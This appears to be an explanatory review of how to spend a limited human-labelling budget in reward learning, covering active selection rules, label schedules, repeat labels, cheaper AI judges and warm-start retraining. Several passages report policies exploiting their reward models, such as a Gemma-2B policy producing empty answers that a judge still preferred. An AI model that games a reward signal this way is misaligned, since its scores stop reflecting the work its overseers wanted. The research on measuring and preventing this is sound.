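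Selection seemed to prevent some collapses. Oh and colleagues also gave each policy standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On the harmlessness prompts, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points with random choice and the Beaver judge, and 12.4 points with random choice and DeBERTa. With selection it lost almost nothing. The losses varied widely between runs, as a few failed badly and others were fine. In one Gemma-2B run, the policy eventually gave only empty answers, yet the Beaver judge still preferred it to the starting version more than 70% of the time.

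But this protection was not reliable. On the general instructions, runs with selected samples lost more than 9 points on average in three combinations of policy and judge, as did runs with random samples. With Llama-3.2-3B and the DeBERTa judge, only the runs with selected samples lost points.

Oh and colleagues tested just one selection rule, and it is very different from disagreement. The rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy's answers are most unpredictable. Among those, it picks the pairs with the largest implied reward gap. DPO has no separate reward model, so the implied reward of an answer is

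β × log(current probability of the answer / its probability under the starting policy)

where β is a constant. A large gap means that training has already raised the probability of one answer much more than that of the other. If the gap is 4, the policy in effect predicts the winner with 98% confidence. A label that confirms this prediction adds very little. Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs whose outcome was in dispute, so the failure of this rule says little about theirs. They also tried updating the policy without a reward model, and it did much worse than their online procedure.

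### When large quality gaps help

Large gaps can be useful, though, if the program estimates them in another way. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 open language models. An ensemble estimated the quality of each answer and how uncertain that estimate was, a selection rule chose two of the answers, and a language model judged them. After collecting the labels, the researchers used them to train a new reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO.

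One of their rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair for which the quality gap could plausibly be largest. Suppose the estimated rewards are as follows:

| Answer | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| B | 4 | 1 to 7 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

DeltaUCB selects B and C for feedback because B could beat C by as much as 6.5, a larger margin than in any other pair. InfoMax, which considers only uncertainty, selects A and B because the probability that B beats A could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 95%, while the probability that B beats C is at least 38%.

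Another rule, DRTS, draws two plausible sets of rewards from the ensemble's estimates. It picks the best answer according to one set and the worst according to the other. A third, DTS, picks the best answer according to each set, so it usually compares two good answers. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points. The policy column averages four tests, and the reward-model column uses RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

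| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS (two likely winners) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS (likely best against likely worst) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB (largest plausible gap) | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse policy than random choice and a reward model about as good. DeltaUCB was better than random choice for both. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two gap-based rules did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Active selection saved fewer labels for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on the full set without active selection.

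The large advantage for policies depends partly on DPO, which uses the two answers as examples of what to do and what to avoid. A pair with a very good and a very bad answer gives a clear example of each, even if the winner was easy to predict. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection did remarkably well once there was plenty of data, although the gap-based rules still needed fewer labels to reach their best results.

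The answers also came from 30 fixed models that differ greatly in ability. Images from one generator and one prompt would differ much less in quality. The policy being trained didn't write the answers, so this experiment doesn't test selection in a loop where the policy keeps changing.

### Boundary Lookahead

The case most like one user with a small budget comes from assistive robotics. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) considers a wearable device whose settings affect the user's body in ways the program can't predict at first. For each question, the user tries a new setting and compares it with the previous one. The program learns both how the settings affect the user and which results the user prefers.

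Their rule, Boundary Lookahead, works in four steps:

1. Find a set of settings for which it is unclear whether the user would prefer them to the current one.
2. For each setting that the user could try next, predict the likely results and answers.
3. Update both models as if each of those answers had been given.
4. Choose the setting that is expected to leave the least uncertainty across the whole set from step 1.

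The last step is the main difference from choosing by information gain, or mutual information, which counts only what the program would learn from the next comparison. Park and Collins simulated 30 users whose preferences depended on eight measured results. To predict 90% of choices correctly on a mix of easy and hard test pairs, the program needed 958 questions with random choice, 563 with information gain and 413 with Boundary Lookahead. At two minutes per question, Boundary Lookahead would save a user about 18 hours compared with random choice. When the test left out the hardest pairs, Boundary Lookahead needed about 50 questions.

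Information gain was less dependable, doing worse than random choice on the easiest test pairs and when the number of measured results was highest. Park and Collins think that with many dimensions, information gain tends to pick questions in regions with so little data that the plausible reward functions disagree simply because they extrapolate differently. An ensemble of reward models could have the same problem with strange images.

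Learning preferences more accurately also didn't always produce a better final setting. When the program could choose any setting, Boundary Lookahead and information gain gave similar results after 1,000 questions. Boundary Lookahead was better when the program had to reuse what it had learned under 210 different restrictions on the settings. Most of the simulated users had preferences with the mathematical form the program assumed. Boundary Lookahead remained accurate for three other kinds of user, but Park and Collins haven't yet tried it on people.

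### What could explain the conflicting results

Differences in design explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Selection helps more when the pool contains many useless pairs. If 60% of random pairs differ only in wording and the reward model learns nothing from their labels, a rule that avoids those pairs needs only 40% as many labels, even if it chooses at random among the rest. This probably accounts for part of the gain that Asghari and colleagues found. Someone training an image generator could get some of the same benefit by removing near-duplicates, without estimating uncertainty.

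How well a selection rule works also depends on the estimate it uses. Asghari and colleagues used an ensemble of 100 members and had updated it more than 300 times by 20,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues used three members, while Oh and colleagues used no ensemble and relied on the policy's own probabilities. After the first round of the running example, with only 20 scores, an ensemble's disagreement would be a worse guide than in either of the studies that used one.

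Another difference is that DPO trains the policy on the labelled pair itself, so a pair that is informative about the user can still be a poor training example. In the running example, the labels train only the reward model, so the reward-model column for ActiveUltraFeedback is the better guide. In that column, InfoMax roughly tied with random choice, while DeltaUCB beat random choice by 6 points.

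Researchers also measure success differently. Boundary Lookahead more than halved the number of questions needed to predict preferences, and several rules in the previous section made reward models more accurate than random choice did. These gains can shrink or disappear once a policy trains on the rewards, as the small policy improvements from CRED suggested. Of the studies here that favour selection, only the one by Asghari and colleagues followed a policy that kept changing in response to the selected labels.

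For a user with 400 scores, picking a few images at random in each round is worthwhile whatever rule selects the rest. Four out of every 20 would give 80 random scores by the end. Comparing each of these scores with the reward model's prediction, before the model trains on it, gives a fair estimate of accuracy on the generator's ordinary images. Scores for selected images can't provide that estimate, because the rule chose those images for being unusual.

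## Spreading a fixed budget over time, samples and labellers

The running example divides 400 scores evenly among 20 rounds, uses each score on a new image, and relies on one person. With the same budget, the user could give more of the scores early, score some images twice, or have a cheaper judge do some of the scoring.

### Early and late labels

Early labels help to prevent a bad start, because a policy that learns bad behaviour from a barely trained reward model may never unlearn it. To reduce this risk in the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 passes over the initial labels before the policy began to learn. But early labels are spent on mostly poor samples from an untrained policy, while late labels cover what the policy currently does.

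The team's compromise, which they called label annealing, was to ask for many labels at first and fewer later. For the robots, they collected 25% of the comparisons from a randomly initialised policy before training. After T frames of training, they asked for labels at a rate proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

The labelling rate falls to half its initial value by frame 2 million and to a tenth by frame 18 million. In a run of 20 million frames, half of the remaining labels would be used by about frame 4.6 million. If each round of the running example stood for a million frames, the user would give 100 scores before training, 51 in the first round and 6 in the last. The Atari schedule was less front-loaded, with 500 of the 5,500 comparisons made before training and a slower decline afterwards.

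Human labels followed these schedules only roughly, because the contractors worked at uneven rates. Christiano and colleagues attribute the hopping robot's irregular progress to one contractor who departed from the schedule. They also suspect that bursts of labelling on Atari concentrated too many labels on a narrow range of situations.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared label annealing with a constant rate in *B-Pref*, which the 2017 experiments hadn't done. They trained PEBBLE on simulated robots with a judge that never made mistakes, using constant, decaying and increasing schedules with the same total number of questions. The decaying schedule started with twice as many questions per session as the constant one, and the increasing schedule with half as many. Neither brought a big gain over the constant one in most tasks.

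*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes R4, a method that learns from ratings and asks for more of them early in training. R4 did about as well without the early emphasis in two of three tasks. Older methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, did worse with the same schedule than with a constant rate.

There is also an argument for asking more questions later. If the program keeps all its old clips and draws pairs from the whole collection, the oldest clips have the most chances to be chosen. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) works out how uneven this becomes. When labels arrive at a constant rate while the collection grows to N clips, the expected number of labels for a pair is proportional to

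1/(m − 1) − 1/N

where m is the position of the newer clip in the order of arrival. With 100 clips, a pair whose newer clip came 11th gets 81 times as many labels as one whose newer clip came 91st. To even this out, the program can restrict each batch of questions to pairs that include a new clip, and make the batch proportional to the number of such pairs. If the clips arrive in five groups of 20, a budget of 400 comparisons then splits into about 15, 48, 80, 112 and 145.

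This bias doesn't arise in the running example, where the user scores only new images. A pretrained generator also makes recognisable pictures from the start, so its early samples are more useful than those of a robot moving at random. A constant rate therefore seems a good default, perhaps with a larger first round.

### Few large rounds or many small ones

Small rounds let new labels correct the policy sooner, but they leave the reward model with fewer scores before the first policy update. If a budget of 400 scores is split into four rounds of 100, the reward model starts with 100 scores and gets three later corrections, while 20 rounds of 20 give it 20 scores at the start and 19 corrections. The user could get most of both advantages by giving 60 scores in the first round and 20 in each of the next 17.

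The evidence mostly favours small rounds. In the fish experiment described earlier, three rounds of 20 labels worked better than a single round of 60. *OLALA* (2020) studies networks that find headings, tables and other parts of a page. It reports that more rounds tended to improve accuracy for the same number of labels, especially when the budget was small. The tasks are very different, but in both cases each round produced a better model for choosing what to label next.

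The main drawbacks of refitting models as labels arrive are computation and waiting. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) describes SURE, which refits its models after every 64 labels instead of after each one. In a large simulated maze, SURE needed about 30 times fewer labels than a simple method that doesn't adapt its choices to reach 90% of the performance possible with every reward labelled, but it used about 20 times as much computation. A budget of 400 labels would allow only about six updates at that batch size.

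For a single user, waiting may be the tighter limit. If retraining and generating new images take five minutes between rounds, 20 rounds add 95 minutes of waiting to 33 minutes of scoring, while four rounds add only 15 minutes of waiting. Spreading the rounds over several days would avoid most of the waiting, but the user's standards may shift between sessions.

Large rounds make more sense with several labellers. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) collects comparisons in batches partly so that people can answer at the same time. When there are several labellers, each should take part in every round. If one person scores the first ten rounds and a stricter person scores the rest, the reward model can fit the lower scores as a fall in quality.

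An experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) divided its labels the same way as the running example. Five volunteers gave 400 comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm to open a window, with 20 comparisons after every 10,000 steps. PEBBLE performed poorly with so few labels. A method that started with a rough, hand-written reward and learned a correction from the labels improved faster and succeeded more often. The volunteers also saw each clip's total reward and were told to treat it only as a loose reference, but seeing it may have made their answers more consistent than ordinary human judgments.

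### New samples or repeat labels

If labels are often wrong, it may seem sensible to ask each question several times and take a majority vote. Suppose each answer to a comparison has an independent 25% chance of being wrong. A majority of three is wrong when at least two answers are wrong:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%

Taking the majority of three labels reduces the error rate from 25% to 15.6% but uses three times as many labels. With 400 labels, the user could judge 400 pairs once or 133 pairs three times. By the entropy formula given earlier, a single answer carries at most 0.19 bits about which image is better, and a majority carries 0.37 bits. The totals are about 75 bits for single labels and 50 for majorities, so it is better to label new pairs.

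Part of the loss comes from asking for a third label when the first two agree. Skipping it in those cases cuts the average to 2.4 labels per pair, which raises the number of pairs to 168 and the total to 63 bits. The vote also discards information, because a 3–0 result is right 96% of the time and a 2–1 result only 75%, the same as a single label. Training the reward model on all three labels is better than training it on the winner alone.

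Repeat labels are even less useful when the labels are scores and the reward model is a linear head on frozen features. Two scores for one image then reduce the uncertainty by exactly as much as one score each for two images with identical features. Scoring a second image that differs in a useful way reduces it more. Repeating a score is worthwhile mainly when no other useful images are available, or when producing a new image takes far more resources than collecting a score.

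Repeated labels look more useful in experiments on classification. *ActiveLab* (2023) compares a program that can request labels only for new examples with one that can also request relabelling of old ones. Both programs started with 500 labelled examples and a pool of 1,500 others, and requested 100 labels at a time. The second program was at least as accurate, and relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. The two programs also used different selection rules, so relabelling may not explain all of the difference. In medical scans and historical documents, *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) found that using a fixed budget to label fewer images repeatedly reduced accuracy very little, but didn't always help.

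These results can be reconciled with the calculation above, because a program doesn't have to repeat every label. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) proposes relabelling only the examples most likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 of 200 comparisons are wrong, and a reward model trained on the other labels strongly predicts the opposite answer for 40 comparisons, including 15 of the wrong ones. Asking again about those 40 takes a tenth as many questions as asking two more times about all 200. The program shouldn't simply replace the old answers with the model's predictions, because some of those 40 answers will be genuine preferences.

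Lee, Smith and colleagues found that PEBBLE and a newer version of the 2017 method often did badly when the simulated judge gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Softening the labels during training didn't solve the problem.

A few repeats are also useful for measuring drift and noise in the user's scores. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) notes that people's scores during live training are inconsistent over time, which makes it hard to fit a stable reward model to them. In the running example, the user could rescore one image from an earlier round in each round after the first, without seeing the old score. This would use less than 5% of the budget. If the second score tends to be lower, the user has probably become stricter. The standard deviation of the differences, divided by √2, estimates the random noise in a single score.

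### When the labeller doesn't notice the difference

Repeating a question works best when errors are independent slips. It is much less effective if the person overlooks the same detail every time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by adding two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward the person would assign after considering everything relevant. The factor β measures how much attention the person gives to the difference between A and B, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the image on the left. This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model when β = 1 and η = 0. If both are zero, the person is equally likely to choose A or B, however large the difference in reward.

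An even split can therefore mean that two images are equally good, or that one is better but the difference is hard to notice. Labels alone can't distinguish these cases, because a gap of 5 seen with an attention of 0.1 gives the same probabilities as a gap of 0.5 seen with full attention. A rule that selects pairs with uncertain outcomes may keep choosing pairs that the user can't judge properly.

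To identify the better sample with at most a 5% chance of error, Xing proves that the number of labels must be at least

3.24 / (β² × gap²)

For a gap of 1, a slightly tighter version of the bound gives a minimum of 4 labels when β is 1 and 82 when β is 0.2. When attention is low, doubling β is worth four times as many labels, because β is squared in the bound. If the project has a fixed number of labelling hours, spending longer on each label yields more information in total whenever β rises faster than the square root of the time spent. For example, if looking for 10 seconds instead of 5 raised β from 0.5 to 0.8, half as many labels would carry about 28% more information in total.

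Uneven attention can also produce the wrong ranking even when the majority is right for every pair. Suppose a user compares each pair of three images 100 times. A beats B 60 times and C 60 times, while B beats C 88 times because C's flaw is obvious next to B. B has 128 wins in total and A has 120, so the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, even though A wins most of its comparisons with B. More labels of the same kind won't change that ranking.

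Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes comparing pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers. The win rates contained more circular patterns than chance would produce under any single set of scores. But the effect was small, and combining votes from different people on different prompts could also have caused it.

Response times may help show how much two options differ. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. A choice alone contained almost no information about the size of the gap, while the response time contained a little, about 0.035 bits. Judging angles differs from judging taste, but a labelling program can record response times without any extra work for the user.

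### What a person's time costs

The number of labels is an imperfect measure of human effort. A person must examine two samples to make a comparison, so 400 comparisons can take about twice as long as 400 scores. The simulated tests of R4 gave both kinds of method the same number of labels, but the researchers point out that a person would have had to examine twice as many clips for the comparison methods.

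Christiano and colleagues found that longer video clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame. Beyond a certain length, judging time rose roughly in proportion to clip length, and they chose the shortest clips in that range.

Other kinds of question could also make better use of time. *Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes asking people to rank several items or pick the best example, and choosing each question by how much it reveals for the time it takes. Ranking four images can convey up to 4.6 bits, while a pairwise comparison can convey up to 1. But if the ranking takes 20 seconds and the comparison takes 4, the comparison conveys slightly more per second. Choosing questions this way saved time on a task where people judged the sentiment of words. The method assumes that answers don't affect one another, which may not be true when people get tired.

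If the user gives all 400 scores in one sitting, fatigue means the least careful scores come at the end, when the images are best and the differences between them are probably smallest. Short sessions would reduce this problem.

Giving ratings isn't necessarily exhausting. In R4's human study, eight people gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated control tasks, and they rated the overall workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But this is weak evidence of how someone would feel after 400 ratings. People also used the rating scale differently, with the number of levels they used ranging from 4 to 12.

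The price of a label varies with the task. The 2017 estimate of $36 in labour per Atari run assumed about 5,000 labels in five hours, or 0.7 cents each. The $25 for computing paid for about a day on a rented machine. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human preference example for a language model at $1.30, about 180 times as much, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 45,000 examples. Reading or writing a conversation takes much longer than glancing at two short clips.

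### People or cheaper labellers

A language model can judge answers for much less than the $1.30 that a human label costs. Banerjee and colleagues generated conversations with one open model and had another choose the better answers, for 1 to 2 cents per example. They spent equal amounts on human and synthetic examples and used them to train three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

On helpfulness, the synthetic examples did at least as well as the human ones for budgets up to $1,000, and most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars. Human examples became competitive only at $13,000, which bought 10,000 of them, and they beat the best synthetic result in two of the three models. On summarising posts, the human examples never matched the synthetic ones.

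Training on a small human dataset could make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of comparisons with reference summaries before training but only 21% after training on 307 human examples, and it needed about 6,000 examples to recover its original win rate. The source of the labels also mattered. Examples based on Reddit scores eventually made all three models worse at giving helpful answers, while examples from annotators with explicit instructions kept improving the results.

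Combining human and synthetic examples worked poorly. With a budget of $13,000, Banerjee and colleagues tried spending 95% to 99% on human examples and the rest on synthetic ones. Even a 99-to-1 split buys slightly more synthetic examples than human ones, because the synthetic ones are so much cheaper. Average results were nearly always worse than those from the better source alone. In one case, mixed data won 52% to 56% of comparisons, while human data alone won 59% and synthetic data alone won 72%.

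These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the labeller, because the human and synthetic datasets also contained different prompts and answers. The researchers trained the models directly on the examples, without a separate reward model. Another language model judged the results, but it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

The findings apply even less directly to personal taste. A general judge predicts what people tend to like, which may differ from what this user likes. If it agrees with the user 70% of the time, extra labels from it will mostly teach the reward model the judge's preferences. HERO's success against PickScore, described earlier, is an example of this limit. A cheap judge could first remove obviously broken images, so that the user can use all 400 scores to express taste.

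A small expert budget can also train the cheaper labeller. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, tested this with Llama 2, an open language model from 2023:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of up to 16,800 prompts.
2. An expert scores a small number of these answers. In the experiments, the expert was a GPT model.
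3. A second copy of Llama 2 learns to imitate the expert's evaluations.
4. This copy scores the remaining answers, and the policy trains on the best and worst answer to each prompt.

An evaluator trained on 1,700 expert labels could label about 15,000 pairs. Training the policy on those pairs raised its scores on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to instructions, and MMLU, which tests knowledge, by about one percentage point. Training only on the pairs labelled by the expert raised them by less than 0.1 points. The table shows the changes in percentage points when the program randomly chose which answers the expert labelled.

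| Expert labels | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU with five examples | MMLU without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.61 | −0.83 | +0.19 |
| 1,200 | +1.42 | +0.62 | +0.35 |
| 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| 4,800 | +0.86 | +1.20 | −0.23 |

More expert labels didn't always produce a better policy, even though the evaluator kept getting more accurate. Chen and colleagues suspect a form of overoptimisation, but many of the differences are within the variation between runs. At the smallest budget, they held back at least half of the labels to check the evaluator. The experiment covered only one round, so the evaluator never had to adapt to a changed policy.

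Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, repeated the process over several rounds and asked the expert for written comments as well as scores. They again used a strong language model as the expert. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with a second copy as the reward model. They first trained the reward model on expert feedback, then updated it at fixed intervals with feedback on the policy's latest stories.

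They measured success against a policy trained on the expert's own scores for roughly 100,000 samples. The last column shows how much of that policy's improvement each schedule achieved.

| Schedule | Initial expert labels | Labels per later round | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Light | 9,000 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% |

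All three schedules put twice as many labels in the initial set as in each later round. The interval between updates made little difference within a reasonable range. In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan alignment research experiments and recovered the full improvement with a tenth of the expert labels. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

The written comments mattered a great deal. When the reward model was trained on scores alone, with as much data as in the heavy schedule, the policy began to exploit it within 200 training steps after every update. Comments alone worked as well as comments with scores. A small head on image features can't process comments, but a reward model built on a language model that also takes images as input might be able to. At 30 seconds per comment, though, writing 400 comments would take more than three hours.

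Ye and Benton also tried putting the expert's guidance in the reward model's instructions without retraining it. A language model needed only ten examples of the expert's feedback to produce each set of guidelines. This method recovered up to 35% of the improvement on the story task with about 3,000 expert labels, but they used most of those labels to choose between sets of guidelines and to check whether the policy was still improving. A single check used 100 labels, a quarter of the budget in the running example.

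## Which weights to start from at each retraining

Spreading 400 scores over 20 rounds means retraining the reward model 20 times. Each retraining can start from fresh random weights or from the previous round's weights, and it can use all the scores so far or only the newest batch.

### Three procedures and their cost

The pseudocode shows the three usual combinations. A real program would contain only one of the options A, B and C.

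```
labels = []
weights = random_weights()

for round in 1 to 20:
    new = 20 scores from the user
    labels = labels + new

    A. Fresh start:    weights = random_weights()
                       weights = train(weights, labels, passes = 5)

    B. Warm start:     weights = train(weights, labels, passes = 5)

    C. Single update:  weights = train(weights, new, passes = 1)

    train the policy against the updated reward model
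```

If the reward model includes pretrained layers, a fresh start returns those layers to their pretrained weights and makes only the new layers random.

One pass per round over all the scores collected so far totals 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 4,200 training examples, and five passes per round total 21,000.

| Procedure | Examples processed | Times the final weights have trained on a first-round score | Times they have trained on a last-round score |
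|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | 21,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Warm start | 21,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Single update | 400 | 1 | 1 |

Fresh and warm starts take the same amount of computation here, but a warm start gives the oldest scores 20 times as many passes as the newest. The oldest scores describe images from an earlier version of the generator, and each extra pass increases the risk that the reward model memorises them.

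For a small network on frozen CLIP embeddings, the compute needed for refitting hardly matters. A head with 512 inputs and one layer of 64 units has about 33,000 weights. Training it on 21,000 examples takes roughly four billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds, while the user spends 33 minutes scoring. Refitting takes much more compute when the reward model is a large language model or there are many rounds. With 4,000 labels in 200 rounds of 20, five passes per round would process about two million examples. That is almost 100 times the 21,000 above, with only ten times as many labels.

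The starting weights don't matter for a linear head with a penalty on large weights, because both the squared error and the Bradley–Terry loss then have a single best solution, which training reaches from any starting weights. The choice between a fresh and a warm start only affects networks with more than one trainable layer.

### Worse generalisation after a warm start

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that starting from the previous weights can make a network less accurate than starting from random ones, even when the previous weights already fit most of the labels. They trained an 18-layer image classifier on half of the training photos from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, and then continued on the full training set. A second network started from random weights and was trained on the full set from the beginning. Both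 fit the training photos almost perfectly, but the warm-started network classified 51.7% of new photos correctly, compared with 56.2% for the one that started from random weights.

The gap also appeared with a different training algorithm (74.4% against 78.0%) and in a simple three-layer network (37.4% against 39.0%). Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, showed no significant gap. The gap was larger when the first portion of data was smaller, which is a bad sign for the running example, where the first round supplies only 5% of the final scores. Even a few passes over the first half of the photos were enough to hurt the result.

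Ash and Adams tried many learning rates and batch sizes. Some warm-started networks matched the freshly initialized ones, but they took just as long to train, and their final weights barely resembled their starting weights.

One likely cause is an imbalance between old and new data. A network that already fits the old photos gets almost no error signal from them, so the new photos produce much larger gradients. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, suggest that such a network keeps the features it learned from the early data when it should replace them. Weights also tend to grow during training, which makes each update smaller relative to the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective learning rate halves for Adam, a widely used training algorithm, and falls to a quarter for plain gradient descent. Lyle and colleagues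 improved warm-started image classifiers by rescaling the weights to their original size and temporarily raising the learning rate.

### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams proposed a compromise called shrink and perturb. Before each retraining, the program changes every weight as follows:

starting weight = λ × old weight + noise

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the noise is a small random number that averages zero. Setting λ = 1 with no noise gives an ordinary warm start, while λ = 0 leaves only the noise, which is a fresh start. Ash and Adams gave a network 1,000 more photos in each round and found that λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of fresh starts with much less training time. Some smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than fresh starts and were still faster.

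Shrinking the weights keeps most of what the network has learned while making its predictions less confident. In a three-layer network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by 0.6 multiplies the output by 0.6³, or 0.216. A reward model built this way would still rank the images in the same order, but a reward gap of 4 would shrink to 0.86, and the predicted chance that the user prefers the better image would fall from 98% to 70%. The old comparisons then produce errors again, so they contribute to training alongside the new ones.

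If the reward model predicts scores, the program should subtract the average score from the labels before training and add it back to the predictions. Otherwise, shrinking the weights would turn a predicted 8 into a 1.7.

### Regularisation and noisy labels

The networks that Ash and Adams trained lacked several standard protections against overfitting, which is partly why their accuracy was low. In *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 15,000 image classifiers to see whether resetting weights still helps when those protections are in place. In most experiments, they kept the data fixed and applied shrink and perturb several times during training. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 83.8% to 88.8% when nothing else limited overfitting. When they trained on altered copies of the photos, lowered the learning rate during training and penalized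 large weights, accuracy was 95.0% without shrink and perturb and 94.7% with it.

They also repeated the warm-start comparison, with photos arriving in five instalments. Without other protections, warm starts again did much worse than fresh ones. With all three protections, fresh starts, warm starts and shrink and perturb were about equally accurate.

Studies disagree on whether a penalty on large weights is enough by itself. Ash and Adams found that it didn't close the gap. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that in most small image networks, warm starts with such a penalty did better than training without a warm start, while shrink and perturb helped only slightly. In a larger network, the pattern reversed.

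Wrong labels are the clearest case for resetting. When Zaidi and colleagues gave random labels to 20% or 40% of the training photos, resetting improved accuracy even in well-regularised networks. At 40%, shrink and perturb improved accuracy by more than 15 percentage points on one dataset when the network was also trained at each stage to match its predictions from the previous stage. They suspect that networks learn mislabelled examples late in training, and that a reset makes the network forget them before it becomes confident about them. A user's careless scores are much less wrong than random labels, so the benefit for a reward model would probably be smaller.

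### Primacy bias

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe agents that overfit their first experiences and then can't learn properly from later ones. In an extreme demonstration, they let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then returned to normal training. The robot still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps.

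The researchers then checked whether the bad start had also ruined the data. An agent that made nine updates after every step did not learn to run well. They started a new agent with random weights, the same settings and the failed agent's stored experience. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance, so the stored data was good enough and the old weights were the obstacle. Resetting agents' networks periodically also improved performance, but only if the researchers kept the stored experience.

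A reward model resembles a learned environment model more than an agent. An environment model predicts what will happen after each action, and it trains by supervised learning on data from a changing policy. *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (Qiao, Lyu and Li, 2023) studied systems in which the agent practises inside such a model. On a hopping task, resetting the agent made results worse, and training the environment model five or ten times as often as usual clearly harmed them. Periodically resetting the environment model's last two layers improved results for three of four simulated robots and did not affect the fourth. With a different kind of environment model, the average score across 20 control tasks rose only slightly, from 762 to 783, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

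Qiao and colleagues also repeated the test of reusing data. They took the policy from a run in which the environment model had overfitted and used it to collect the starting data for a new run. The new environment model had lower errors, and its agent learned faster.

Their explanation for why the environment model is the weak point also fits the running example. The agent trains on a huge number of simulated steps, while the environment model trains on a limited amount of real data. Similarly, the image generator can train on thousands of images scored by the reward model, but the reward model has at most 400 human scores to train on.

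### Evidence from reward models

None of the experiments described so far trained a reward model, and the image classifiers were trained on tens of thousands of labels. Work on reward models shows which starting weights researchers usually choose, but provides little evidence about which are better.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this early on with human labels in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They fitted the reward model 20 times during each online run, each time starting from the original pretrained language model with a new random final layer and making a single pass over all the labels so far. In the running example, that schedule would process 4,200 examples. They recommended retraining from scratch in future work too, because human labels are expensive and there will never be very many of them.

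Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also restarted from the same base model in each of four rounds, with a larger reward model in place of the human. They varied which labels they trained on, and using the labels from every round produced much better policies than using only the latest round's or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. This supports keeping old labels, but they didn't test whether to keep old weights.

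*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) tests two opposite ways of retraining language models with DPO, which has no separate reward model. The main experiments reset the weights and refitted on all the labels after each batch. A follow-up kept the weights and took one gradient step on the newest batch. Choosing pairs by their implied reward gap did better than choosing at random under both procedures, but the paper doesn't compare the two.

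A more recent project kept the old weights and added a safeguard. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends an existing reward model for images to the output of a newer generator. At each step, the program computes one gradient from the new comparisons (g) and one from old comparisons (g_old). If the two point in conflicting directions, it removes the conflicting part:

g − (g · g_old / |g_old|²) × g_old

For example, if g is (1, −1) and g_old is (0, 1), the program uses (1, 0). The second weight stays the same because the new data would have moved it in the direction that worsens predictions on the old data. The final model predicted preferences on an older test set 9.8 percentage points better than its predecessor, but it also had a newer underlying network and 200,000 more comparisons, so the gain can't be attributed to the way it handled old weights. For a single user, the safeguard may not be desirable,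 because it would resist a real change in taste.

Fresh starts seem the better default for a small reward model, since they take only seconds and avoid the known risks. But with few labels, two random starts can lead to quite different reward functions, so the policy's target may jump from one round to the next. Averaging several freshly trained networks would reduce the jumps. If the reward model is too large to retrain from scratch, shrink and perturb is a reasonable substitute.

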